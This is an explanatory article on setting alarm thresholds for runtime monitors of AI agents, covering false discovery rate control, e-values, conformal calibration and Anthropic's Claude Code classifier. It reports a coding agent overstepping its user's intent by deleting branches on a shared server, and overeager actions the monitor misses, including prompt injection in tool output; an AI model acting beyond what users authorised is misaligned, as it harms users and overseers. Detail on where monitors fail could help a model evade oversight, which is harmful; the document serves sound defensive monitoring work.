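# Controlling false alarms when monitoring AI agents whose behavior keeps changing

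## What a monitor's threshold does and why false alarms are hard to bound

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files and calls web services, then reads the results and acts again. A runtime monitor is a second system that gives each action, or each finished task, a score meant to track danger as the agent works, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such monitors over coding agents, because agents act faster than people can read and a single command run in the wrong place can do lasting damage.

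Factories, hospitals and network security teams have long had to decide how unusual a reading must be before someone investigates. Lowering this threshold catches more harm but can overwhelm reviewers with alarms about harmless work. Operators usually set it at a level that few harmless cases exceeded in past data. This method is unreliable for agents because their harmless behavior keeps changing. A threshold tuned on one model version can produce several times as many alarms on the next, even when nothing harmful is happening. Statisticians have several remedies but disagree about which quantity a monitor should control.

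### One run through a monitor

A run is one complete execution of a task, and a step is one action within it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and some of the incidents that prompted it. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete them. This was hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

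In the monitor Anthropic later built, many steps never get a score. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so a fixed list lets those steps through. Edits inside the project folder also pass, since people can review them later in version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A fast first stage outputs a single yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage runs only if the first outputs "block". It reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The branch deletion is one of the commands Anthropic designed this pipeline to stop.

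When the monitor blocks an action, the run continues and the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the monitor stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it terminates the process.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of such a system. Each interaction t produces a score. A statistic W_t combines the scores up to that point, and the alarm time is the first t at which W_t exceeds a threshold b. In Claude Code's rule for single steps, W_t is the latest verdict. In its rule for handing over to the user, W_t is a count of refusals. Other designs use the highest score in the run or the average. The highest of 200 harmless scores is usually higher than the highest of 20, so a threshold on the maximum is more likely to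 cause false alarms in long runs. An average can miss one disastrous command among hundreds of harmless ones because that command barely changes it. Designers also choose what happens after an alarm, and Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature as options.

False alarms can be counted per step or per run, and anyone comparing two monitors has to check which one the published rates use. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%, both counted per step. At 0.4%, if errors were independent, a harmless run with 50 checked steps would have an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block, and a run with 200 would have a 55% chance. The errors are probably not independent, because an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar next.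 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contain a block, but this includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

The second stage also makes the monitor miss more of the cases it should catch. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The full pipeline missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first stage, which flags actions more readily.

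### Why an unusual step is weak evidence of harm

Computer security has long used anomaly detection, which Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. This strategy can catch attacks nobody has written a rule for, but it depends on a stable idea of what is usual, which is missing for agents whose behavior keeps changing.

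According to Xie, the mix of prompts, the users, the documents a system retrieves, the tools, the model itself, and the policy that governs refusals all change after deployment. Users also adapt to earlier answers, so a system's inputs depend partly on its past outputs. Permission settings in Claude Code show how quickly usage can change. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking them, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The monitor changes too. After an outside team attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the repository it protects, which changes its verdicts on harmless steps as well as harmful ones.

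Novel behavior can be weak evidence of harm. Suppose 20% of harmless runs contain a type of step that is new to the monitor, because a new tool came out last week, and 60% of harmful runs do. Seeing such a step triples the odds that a run is harmful. If one run in 100,000 is harmful to begin with, the odds after the alarm are still only about three in 100,000.

Harmful actions can also look ordinary. Pushing code, which means sending it to another repository, is routine if the repository is the team's private one, but leaks the code if it is public. Anthropic describes overeager actions as resembling reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user had authorized. In most of the misses its staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user's words authorized it, an error that no measure of rarity would have prevented.

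Defining harm more clearly can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested classifiers on a synthetic set of 2,643 tool calls, labeled against 28 rules. When Beno clarified the boundaries of the rules with examples and counterexamples, one model's unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 clean actions, while the share of violations it caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Moving a threshold can't achieve both improvements, because it reduces one type of error by increasing the other. At a rate of 4.8% per clean action, an agent that takes hundreds of such actions would still be interrupted unnecessarily many times.

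### A low false alarm rate can still give mostly false alarms

Three quantities describe a monitor's errors, and people often confuse the first two.

- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless units, steps or runs, that trigger an alarm.
- The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false. With V false alarms among R alarms, it is the average value of V / max(R, 1), so a period without any alarms counts as zero.
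- **Power** is the share of harmful runs that trigger an alarm.

The false alarm rate starts from harmless runs and asks how many set off the alarm. The FDR starts from alarms and asks how many came from harmless runs. When harm is rare the answers can differ enormously. Take a company whose agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, with a monitor that has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run and a power of 90%:

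| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless runs, but about 99% of its alarms are false. If it caught every harmful run, it would raise only 10 true alarms instead of nine, alongside the same 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would still leave about 100 false alarms and nine true ones. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

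The argument comes from intrusion detection. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies to computer security a point familiar from medical testing, that people misread a positive result when they forget how rare the disease is. The 2000 journal version considers a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching about 10 records. If detection is perfect and the false alarm rate is one in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms are true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson also cites research on plant operators suggesting that people stop trusting a warning device well before half of its alarms are false.

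Axelsson's intrusion figures were assumptions, and so are the 10 harmful runs in the table. The mechanism holds for any rare harm, but the exact share of false alarms depends on the base rate, which operators seldom know. The base rate can also change while the monitor stays the same. If an attack made 1,000 of the million runs harmful, the monitor would raise about 900 true alarms and 999 false ones, and the share of false alarms would drop from 99% to about 53%.

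Published false alarm rates for agent monitors are often far above 0.1%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of checks that guard an agent's actions, cites earlier work in which formal monitors applied to recorded agent runs caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of benign runs. At a million benign runs a day, that rate would produce 293,000 false alarms daily.

Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that a threshold limiting the error of a single test doesn't usefully limit the share of alarms that are false in a long stream. When anomalies are rare, that share can come arbitrarily close to 1. Requiring no false alarms at all is also impractical, because the chance of at least one approaches certainty as the number of tests grows. Rebjock and colleagues therefore prefer to control the false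 discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. On a day with no harmful runs, every alarm is false, so the FDR for that day equals the chance of raising any alarm. A monitor that keeps it at 10% must raise no alarms on at least nine in ten such days.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and exchangeability

A designer has to define what an alarm means before guaranteeing anything about errors. The null hypothesis is the statement that an alarm rejects. For a single run it might be "this run is harmless"; for a whole deployment it might be "the risk is still below its limit". In the anomaly detection that Rebjock and colleagues study, it is "this observation is normal". A valid test can correctly reject that last hypothesis when a run is unusual but harmless. The engineer who has to read the alarm would still consider it a false alarm, even though the test made no statistical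 error.

A p-value is a number computed from the data that falls at or below any level u with probability at most u if the null hypothesis holds. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at most 0.001 therefore limits the false alarm rate to 0.1%. A simple way to get a p-value is to rank the new run's score against the scores of a calibration set, such as 999 past runs known to be harmless. If the new run is harmless and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest (leaving ties aside). This works whatever the scale or distribution of the scores.

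The argument depends on the calibration runs and the new runs coming "from the same source". The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the two sets of runs together would not change their joint distribution. Without dates, nothing about the harmless runs would help anyone guess which came before deployment and which came after. Xie considers this hard to justify for deployed language models because prompts arrive over time, users adapt, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model.

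Small changes in the distribution of harmless scores can greatly increase false alarms because thresholds sit far out in the tail. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and 0.1% of them exceed the threshold. If a new tool shifts all harmless scores up by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to about 0.5%. A shift of one full standard deviation raises it to 1.8%, so 1,000 false alarms a day become roughly 18,000.

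Monitors also test the data repeatedly, which ordinary p-values do not allow for. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who recomputes a p-value after every few subjects and stops once it drops below 0.05. Each p-value is valid on its own, but in most typical settings this procedure will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1, because the p-value has unlimited chances to fall below 0.05. A monitor that recomputes a p-value for the whole run after each step and alarms at the first small one has the same problem. The p-value also depends on the plan for stopping. Ramdas and Wang give an example of eight coin flips with seven heads, where the last five flips are all heads. The p-value against a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to flip eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row.

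### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

E-values are one way to avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain the idea as a game. A bettor who doubts the null hypothesis starts with $1. Before each observation, the bettor stakes all their wealth on a bet whose expected payoff per dollar, given everything seen so far, is at most $1 if the null hypothesis is true. If B_1, B_2 and so on are the payoffs per dollar, wealth after t observations is K_t = B_1 × B_2 × … × B_t. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to profit, whatever bets they choose and whenever they stop, so getting rich is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis.

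This running wealth is an e-process, so its expected value must be at most 1 under every stopping rule that uses only the data seen so far. Chugg and colleagues warn that a sequence of e-values does not automatically qualify, because someone could stop at whichever value happened to be largest. A running product of payoffs that are each fair given the past always meets this requirement.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns wealth into a limit on false alarms. If the null hypothesis holds, then for any α between 0 and 1,

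Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose each bettor quits when their wealth reaches 1/α dollars. Expected wealth at quitting is still at most $1. Everyone who reached the target holds at least 1/α dollars, so if more than a fraction α of bettors reached it, their money alone would push the average above $1.

Here is a small example for one agent run. Suppose a cheap filter flags steps, and the null hypothesis is that in a harmless run each step has a 10% chance of a flag, whatever came before. The bettor suspects that harmful runs draw flags on 40% of steps. The natural bet pays the ratio of the two probabilities: 0.4/0.1 = 4 per dollar after a flag, and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 otherwise. It is fair under the null hypothesis, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. Now the steps come in:

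| Step | Flag? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | $0.67 |
| 2 | yes | $2.67 |
| 3 | yes | $10.67 |
| 4 | no | $7.11 |
| 5 | yes | $28.44 |
| 6 | yes | $113.78 |

With α = 0.01, the alarm threshold is $100, and the monitor raises an alarm at step six. The monitor can check after every step and still raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless runs. But this guarantee is per run, so a million harmless runs a day could still produce 10,000 false alarms. Reducing that to 1,000 requires raising the threshold to $1,000.

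The bound is often loose. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the 1/α threshold is conservative when monitoring ends after a finite time, in part because some of the expected wealth belongs to runs that never reached the threshold. In the example, a harmless run of 10 steps has only about a 0.24% chance of reaching $100, roughly a quarter of what the inequality allows. Because of this slack, an operator who sticks to the 1/α threshold misses more problems or detects them later than necessary.

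A low balance also doesn't show that a run is safe. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bettor whose bets always return exactly $1 for every $1 staked never gains anything, however false the null hypothesis is. The balance may stay low only because the bets were designed to detect the wrong kind of harm.

The inequality allows stopping at any time, but it holds only while the null hypothesis describes harmless runs correctly. If a new tool raises the flag rate in harmless runs from 10% to 30%, the same bet returns about $1.67 per dollar on average, and a long enough run will almost surely reach $100, typically within about 40 steps.

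### What each approach tries to hold constant

A fixed threshold calibrated on past runs is meant to keep the false alarm rate constant. The number of alarms then grows with traffic, and the share that are false depends on how rare harm is. Alpha-investing and other online methods for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) are designed to limit that share instead, and they adjust the threshold as alarms come in. Related methods based on e-values are designed to do the same when alarms depend on one another. An e-process within a single run limits the chance that a harmless run ever triggers an alarm, however often the monitor checks.

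Tests for harm change the null hypothesis from "this looks normal" to "the risk is still below its limit". They are meant to keep false alarms rare through any benign shift, a change in behavior that leaves the risk within that limit. Designers who expect a monitor to run indefinitely may prefer to fix the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. Other methods adjust the threshold based on what reviewers found in earlier alarms, with the aim of keeping the long-run frequency of errors near a target.

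## The case for a fixed threshold calibrated on past runs

The simplest remedy is to keep one fixed threshold but set it using the scores of past runs that people have confirmed as harmless. This method requires no second model and works with any score, and an auditor can recompute the threshold from a list of past scores.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for this design in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They took scores from existing models, such as Llama Guard, which rates whether a conversation is safe, and calibrated a single threshold to use at every step. The false alarm rate stayed within its target on math problems, single harmful requests and longer attempts to provoke a chatbot. On the math problems, the monitor flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through. Overall, it was competitive with more complex tests based on e-values.

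Those experiments covered text, not agents using tools. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from an unfinished agent run whether the run would fail, then calibrated its threshold for a 10% false alarm rate per run. On average, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on which of four agent benchmarks was used. Failing a task isn't the same as causing harm, but a threshold for detecting harm can be calibrated the same way.

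Calibration can't make up for a poor score. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained scoring model with the word probabilities of the model that wrote the text, power fell from above 90% to around 50% at a target near 30%. Huang and colleagues also tried DeepLog and LogBERT, which score how unusual a log looks. With the same 10% budget, the two detectors caught only 8% to 56% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks. A simpler anomaly score caught most of the failures there, but its alarms came just before the runs ended.

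### Cutoffs that only look calibrated

Anomaly detectors often flag any score more than three standard deviations above the average. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of them are that high. But monitor scores may have a different distribution, and then the share can be as high as 10%.

When a monitor estimates the probability that a run is good, using the target false alarm rate as the cutoff can flag many more good runs than intended. Suppose an operator flags every run rated at 1% or less, expecting to flag at most 1% of good runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the monitor rates 99% of runs at 0.5% and the remaining 1% at 50%, and both ratings are accurate. Good runs then split almost evenly between the two groups, so the rule flags about half of them. This happens because the rating is the probability that a run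 with a given score is good, while the false alarm rate depends on how often good runs get low scores. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a cutoff of this kind meant to give a 40% false alarm rate flagged 60% of successful runs.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of past harmless scores comes closer to the target false alarm rate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the harmless sample exceeded. The true false alarm rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets, because the highest scores in a sample are sometimes low by luck. Cross-validation did no better. Some published monitors accept this error. For example, *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures, uses the plain percentile and treats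 the resulting rate as approximate.

### Conformal risk control

A small correction to the percentile gives a bound that holds for any number of calibration runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the general method. In the case of false alarms, with n harmless calibration runs and a target rate α, the operator picks the lowest threshold λ for which

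(number of calibration runs scoring above λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 runs and a target of 5%, 49 of them may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 50th highest score. The proof is short:

1. Pretend the operator already knows the score of the next harmless run. Add it to the calibration scores, making n + 1 in total, and let λ′ be the lowest threshold that at most a fraction α of them exceed.
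2. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to hold any place among the n + 1. Its chance of exceeding λ′ is therefore at most α.
3. The operator doesn't actually know the new score, so the formula counts it as an alarm in every case. This is the "+ 1" in the numerator. It can only push the threshold up, so λ is at least as high as λ′.
4. Raising a threshold never adds alarms. The new run's chance of exceeding λ is therefore also at most α.

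The threshold is only slightly more cautious than necessary. If no scores tie, the average false alarm rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below α, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes for a robot monitor.

The same method can limit other costs, such as the share of a run's steps that the monitor blocks by mistake. If B is the largest possible cost of a run, the condition becomes

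n/(n + 1) × (average cost in the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Step 4 still requires that the loss never increase as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. The share of a day's alarms that are false doesn't meet the condition, because a higher threshold may remove true alarms before false ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces each loss with its worst value at any higher threshold, but this can make the threshold needlessly strict.

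The bound is also an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, so any particular threshold can do worse than α. With 999 calibration runs and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. If the runs are independent, there is about a 5% chance (0.997^999) that none scored in the top 0.3% of harmless scores, in which case the true false alarm rate is above 0.3%. The chance that the rate is above 0.1% is 37%. With a million harmless runs a day, about one operator in 20 would get more than 3,000 false alarms a day instead of the planned 1,000 until they recalibrated.

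### The order-statistic threshold

An operator who will use one threshold for months may prefer a bound on that threshold's own false alarm rate. Tong and colleagues get this bound by sorting the calibration scores and setting the threshold at the score with a chosen rank, called an order statistic. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the method to agent runs.

Let q be the score that exactly a fraction α of harmless runs exceed. A threshold below q is too low, and any other is safe. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and consider using the k-th as the threshold. It is below q only if at least k of the calibration scores are below q. Each score falls below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the chance of ending up with too low a threshold is

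Pr(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k).

The operator chooses the smallest k that makes this chance at most δ. The threshold's false alarm rate is then at most α with confidence 1 − δ.

With too few runs, no k is large enough. The safest choice is the highest calibration score, k = n, and this is too low with probability (1 − α)^n. That probability is at most δ only if

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

For a 5% rate at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 independent harmless runs. For a 0.1% rate it gives 2,995. Conformal risk control needs only 1/α − 1 runs, because its bound is an average:

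| Target false alarm rate per run | Minimum for a bound on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 299,572 |

Below the minimum, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser tasks. That was too few even for a 10% false alarm rate. The monitor therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao recorded the result as an abstention, not a success.

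With barely the minimum number of calibration cases, the threshold sits at the highest harmless score, so the monitor misses more of what it should catch. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor looked for high-stakes requests to a language model. It ranked a random high-stakes request above a random harmless one about 96% of the time. With 69 calibration cases and a 5% target, however, it caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests. Its false alarm rate on new data was 0.66%, well below the target, but there was too little calibration data to justify a lower threshold. With 372 calibration cases in a different test, Gao could lower the threshold to the 12th highest harmless score. Conformal risk control would have allowed the 18th highest, but without the extra confidence.

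Calibration requires many more runs when harm is rare. For half its alarms to be true, the company in the earlier example needed a false alarm rate of about nine in a million. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence requires about 333,000 harmless runs. The company's agents complete that many in eight hours, but people can't read them all. Only the highest-scoring runs affect the threshold, so if the sample is slightly larger than the minimum, reviewers can start with the highest score and work down until they confirm a harmless run. If they mistake a harmful run for a harmless one, the threshold will be too high and the monitor will miss similar harm.

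Operators can also calibrate on harmful runs to limit the share that the monitor misses, as Schirmer and colleagues do, but such runs are much harder to collect. Anthropic gathered 52 real overeager actions, fewer than the 59 cases needed to certify a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence.

### Why the run's highest score matters

These calculations treat each run as having one score, but most monitors score every step. If an operator calibrates on individual steps instead, the bound applies to steps, and false alarms accumulate over a run. With a false alarm rate of p per step and n independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per step, Gao calculates:

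| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per run | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If we don't know how the steps depend on each other, the false alarm rate for a 10-step run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It stays near 5% when the same harmless quirk raises every score in a run, because the alarms then fall in the same few runs, and it approaches 50% when different steps cause alarms in different runs.

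An operator could aim for a much lower false alarm rate per step. For a run of 20 independent steps, a rate of about 0.26% per step keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. But the operator has to know the number of steps in advance, and the threshold will be too strict if false alarms tend to occur together.

Calibrating on each run's highest score avoids both problems. A run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so a bound on the highest score covers every step in the run. The calibration runs already include any dependence between steps, so nobody has to model it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs because a robot's successive actions are correlated. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that the runs must be exchangeable, but the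 steps within them need not be.

This repair requires more data, because a run of 200 steps now counts as one observation. Repeated attempts at the same task may not count as separate observations either. The test portion of Gao's browser data contained 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs, but only 28 independent harmless task templates. The mix of run lengths also has to stay similar, since longer runs tend to have higher maximum scores.

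It can still make sense to control the false alarm rate per step when a false alarm sets the agent back by only one step. In Claude Code, the agent usually has to retry only once after a mistaken block. Anthropic notes that even its false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be a serious problem in long sessions if every mistaken block ended the session.

### Separate thresholds for each task type

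A bound on the overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose 80% of an agent's harmless runs are coding tasks with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 20% are browser tasks with a rate of 21%. The overall rate is 5%, but anyone who mostly uses the agent for browsing will see a false alarm in about one in five runs. The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If browser tasks grow to 40% of harmless runs, it rises to 9%, even though the rate for each kind of task stays the same.

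Calibrating a separate threshold for each type fixes both problems. With a 5% false-alarm target for each type, the overall rate stays within 5% whatever the mix of types. This removes one common source of drift for agents whose workload keeps changing.

Gao's results hint at such differences. One monitor was meant to detect agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Its false alarm rate was 2.67% across all harmless cases but 14.29% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The evidence is thin because both percentages come from the same two false alarms. The remedy is also hard to apply, as Gao had too few cases in some task groups to calibrate them separately.

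Each task type needs its own calibration set. With 95% confidence, 20 task types require 20 × 59 = 1,180 harmless runs at a 5% target and 59,900 at a 0.1% target. Each threshold still has a 5% risk of being too low, so at least one of the 20 could easily be too low. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the operator can divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum at the 5% target from 59 to 117 runs per type.

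A new task type has no calibration runs. The operator can let the monitor stay silent on it, send every run to a person, or use a threshold from other tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds calibrated on familiar robot tasks to unfamiliar ones. The scores of successful runs looked similar on both, which suggests that the thresholds carried over. But exchangeability holds only approximately between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so the false alarm bound is also approximate. A coding agent that gains access to a company's payment system may differ more from its past runs than a robot that picks up a new object.

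### Deployment has to resemble calibration

These derivations depend on new harmless runs behaving like the calibration runs. Conformal risk control requires the runs to be exchangeable, and the order-statistic threshold requires the stronger condition that they are independent draws from one distribution. The monitor also has to stay the same, and its developers must not have trained it on the calibration runs, because it might then give those runs unusually low scores.

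Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises operators of agents against relying on static thresholds alone. It also warns against setting a baseline at deployment and never updating it, because the monitor will then flag legitimate changes as anomalies. An operator can recalibrate after every new model version or major tool, but each recalibration needs fresh harmless runs, at least 2,995 for a 0.1% false alarm rate, and has a 5% risk of setting the threshold too low. An operator who recalibrates 50 times a year could expect to set the threshold too low two or three times.

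The bound on false alarms doesn't apply until the new calibration is finished. Adding more old runs wouldn't help, because they would only make the threshold more precise for behavior the agent no longer shows. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a threshold certified for a false alarm rate of at most 10% flagged 18.7% of new harmless cases.

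## Alpha-investing and online control of the false discovery rate

A calibrated threshold limits how many harmless runs raise an alarm, but the people who read the alarms care more about how many of those alarms are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for anomaly detection, treats the fraction of false alerts as what operators want to know. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, connect that fraction to alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many alarms ignore them or respond late. At the company in the earlier example, about 99% of alarms were false.

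Online control of the false discovery rate (FDR) is meant to directly limit the share of alarms that are false. The operator picks a limit, say 10%, and an algorithm adjusts the threshold after each run to stay within it. An FDR of at most 10% means that at least 90% of alarms are true on average, a share that engineers call precision. For Rebjock and colleagues, the main attraction is that the method requires no labeled examples of harm. The algorithm needs only a p-value for each run.

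The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can control the false discovery rate, but it needs all of the day's p-values at once. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and raises an alarm for the runs with the k smallest p-values. A monitor that has to stop a harmful action can't wait until the end of the day.

### A budget that alarms refill

Alpha-spending is the simplest way to decide each test immediately. The operator chooses thresholds α_1, α_2 and so on that add up to α over the whole stream. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, but the thresholds shrink toward zero regardless of the results.

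Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008) lets the monitor earn back some of its budget. The monitor starts with an amount W, called its alpha-wealth. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) gives the original rule for updating this wealth after testing run t at threshold α_t. The wealth falls by α_t / (1 − α_t) if there is no alarm and rises by α if there is one.

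Suppose α is 0.1, the starting budget is 0.05, and the monitor tests every run at 0.001. The budget lasts for about 50 runs without an alarm, and each alarm adds enough for about 100 more. The monitor can therefore keep using this threshold indefinitely only if roughly one run in 100 raises an alarm.

Alarms can allow more testing because the FDR is based on the share of alarms that are false. After 90 true alarms, a monitor can raise 10 false ones and that share will be only 10%.

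Foster and Stine's rule controls a weaker quantity than the FDR, the modified FDR (mFDR), which divides the expected number of false alarms by the expected number of alarms. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that on nine days out of ten nothing harmful happens and the monitor raises one false alarm, while on the tenth day an attack sets off 91 true alarms. The mFDR is 9%, because 9 of every 100 alarms are false, but the FDR, which averages the daily share of false alarms, is 90%.

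### LORD on a stream of runs

Later algorithms control the FDR itself, under stronger assumptions. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, derive them from a simple estimate. A harmless run tested at threshold α_j has at most an α_j chance of raising an alarm, so the expected number of false alarms after t runs is at most the sum of the thresholds. Dividing by the number of alarms so far, R(t), gives an estimate of the share that are false:

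(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(R(t), 1).

An algorithm that keeps this estimate at or below α controls the mFDR as long as each harmless run's p-value remains valid given the earlier alarms. Controlling the FDR also requires that each harmless run's p-value be independent of all other p-values and that an extra alarm never lower a later threshold. The estimate counts every run as harmless, which makes little difference when harm is rare.

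LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", satisfies these conditions by spreading each reward over future runs. It uses a decreasing sequence γ_1, γ_2 and so on that adds up to 1, and a starting budget w_0. If τ_1, τ_2 and so on are the times of past alarms, the threshold in the improved version of Ramdas and colleagues, LORD++, is

α_t = w_0 γ_t + (α − w_0) γ_(t − τ_1) + α [γ_(t − τ_2) + γ_(t − τ_3) + …],

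where terms for alarms that haven't happened yet are zero. The starting budget pays for the first term. The first alarm adds α − w_0 and each later alarm adds α. The first alarm is worth less because the denominator max(R, 1) is already 1 before any alarm, so it doesn't grow until the second.

The table shows the thresholds for α = 0.1 and w_0 = 0.05. The γ sequence is γ_j = 0.0791 × log(max(j, 2)) / (j × exp(√log j)), the default in onlineFDR, a software package for these methods.

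| Run | Threshold for its p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | no alarm |
| 10 | 0.00020 | no alarm |
| 100 | 0.000021 | first alarm |
| 101 | 0.0028 | no alarm |
| 102 | 0.00062 | second alarm |
| 103 | 0.0060 | no alarm |
| 1,102 | 0.0000077 | no alarm |
| 10,102 | 0.0000007 | no alarm |

The threshold jumps after each alarm and then falls quickly. By the last row, 10,000 runs after the second alarm, a run raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about one in 1.4 million. A company with a million runs a day would reach that point in less than 15 minutes.

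SAFFRON and ADDIS try to waste less of the error budget. SAFFRON deducts from it only for runs with a p-value above a cutoff, usually 0.5. About half of harmless runs should have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number of runs above that cutoff estimates how many runs are harmless. ADDIS also ignores very large p-values, which helps when harmless runs produce more of them than a uniform distribution would. In a simulation by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON detected more false hypotheses than LORD++ once over 5% of the hypotheses were false. Rebjock and colleagues report that the gains typically appear at around 50%. Most operators would expect a share of harmful runs far below either figure.

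These algorithms work well when there are many real effects to find. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 p-values from a project that disables mouse genes and records the effects. A fixed threshold of 0.0001 gave 4,158 discoveries, while LORD++ gave 8,517 and SAFFRON 14,268. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses all the p-values at once, gave 12,907. Nobody knows how many of these discoveries are correct, but there were probably many real effects, since about a fifth of the p-values were significant before any correction.

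### Alpha-death and piggybacking

An agent monitor may have far fewer harmful runs to find. If 10 runs in a million are harmful, they are 100,000 runs apart on average. After that many runs, an earlier alarm adds about three in 100 million to the LORD++ threshold. After a long stretch without alarms, the thresholds are so low that only an extremely small p-value can trigger one, and without alarms the budget never recovers. Ramdas and colleagues call this problem alpha-death.

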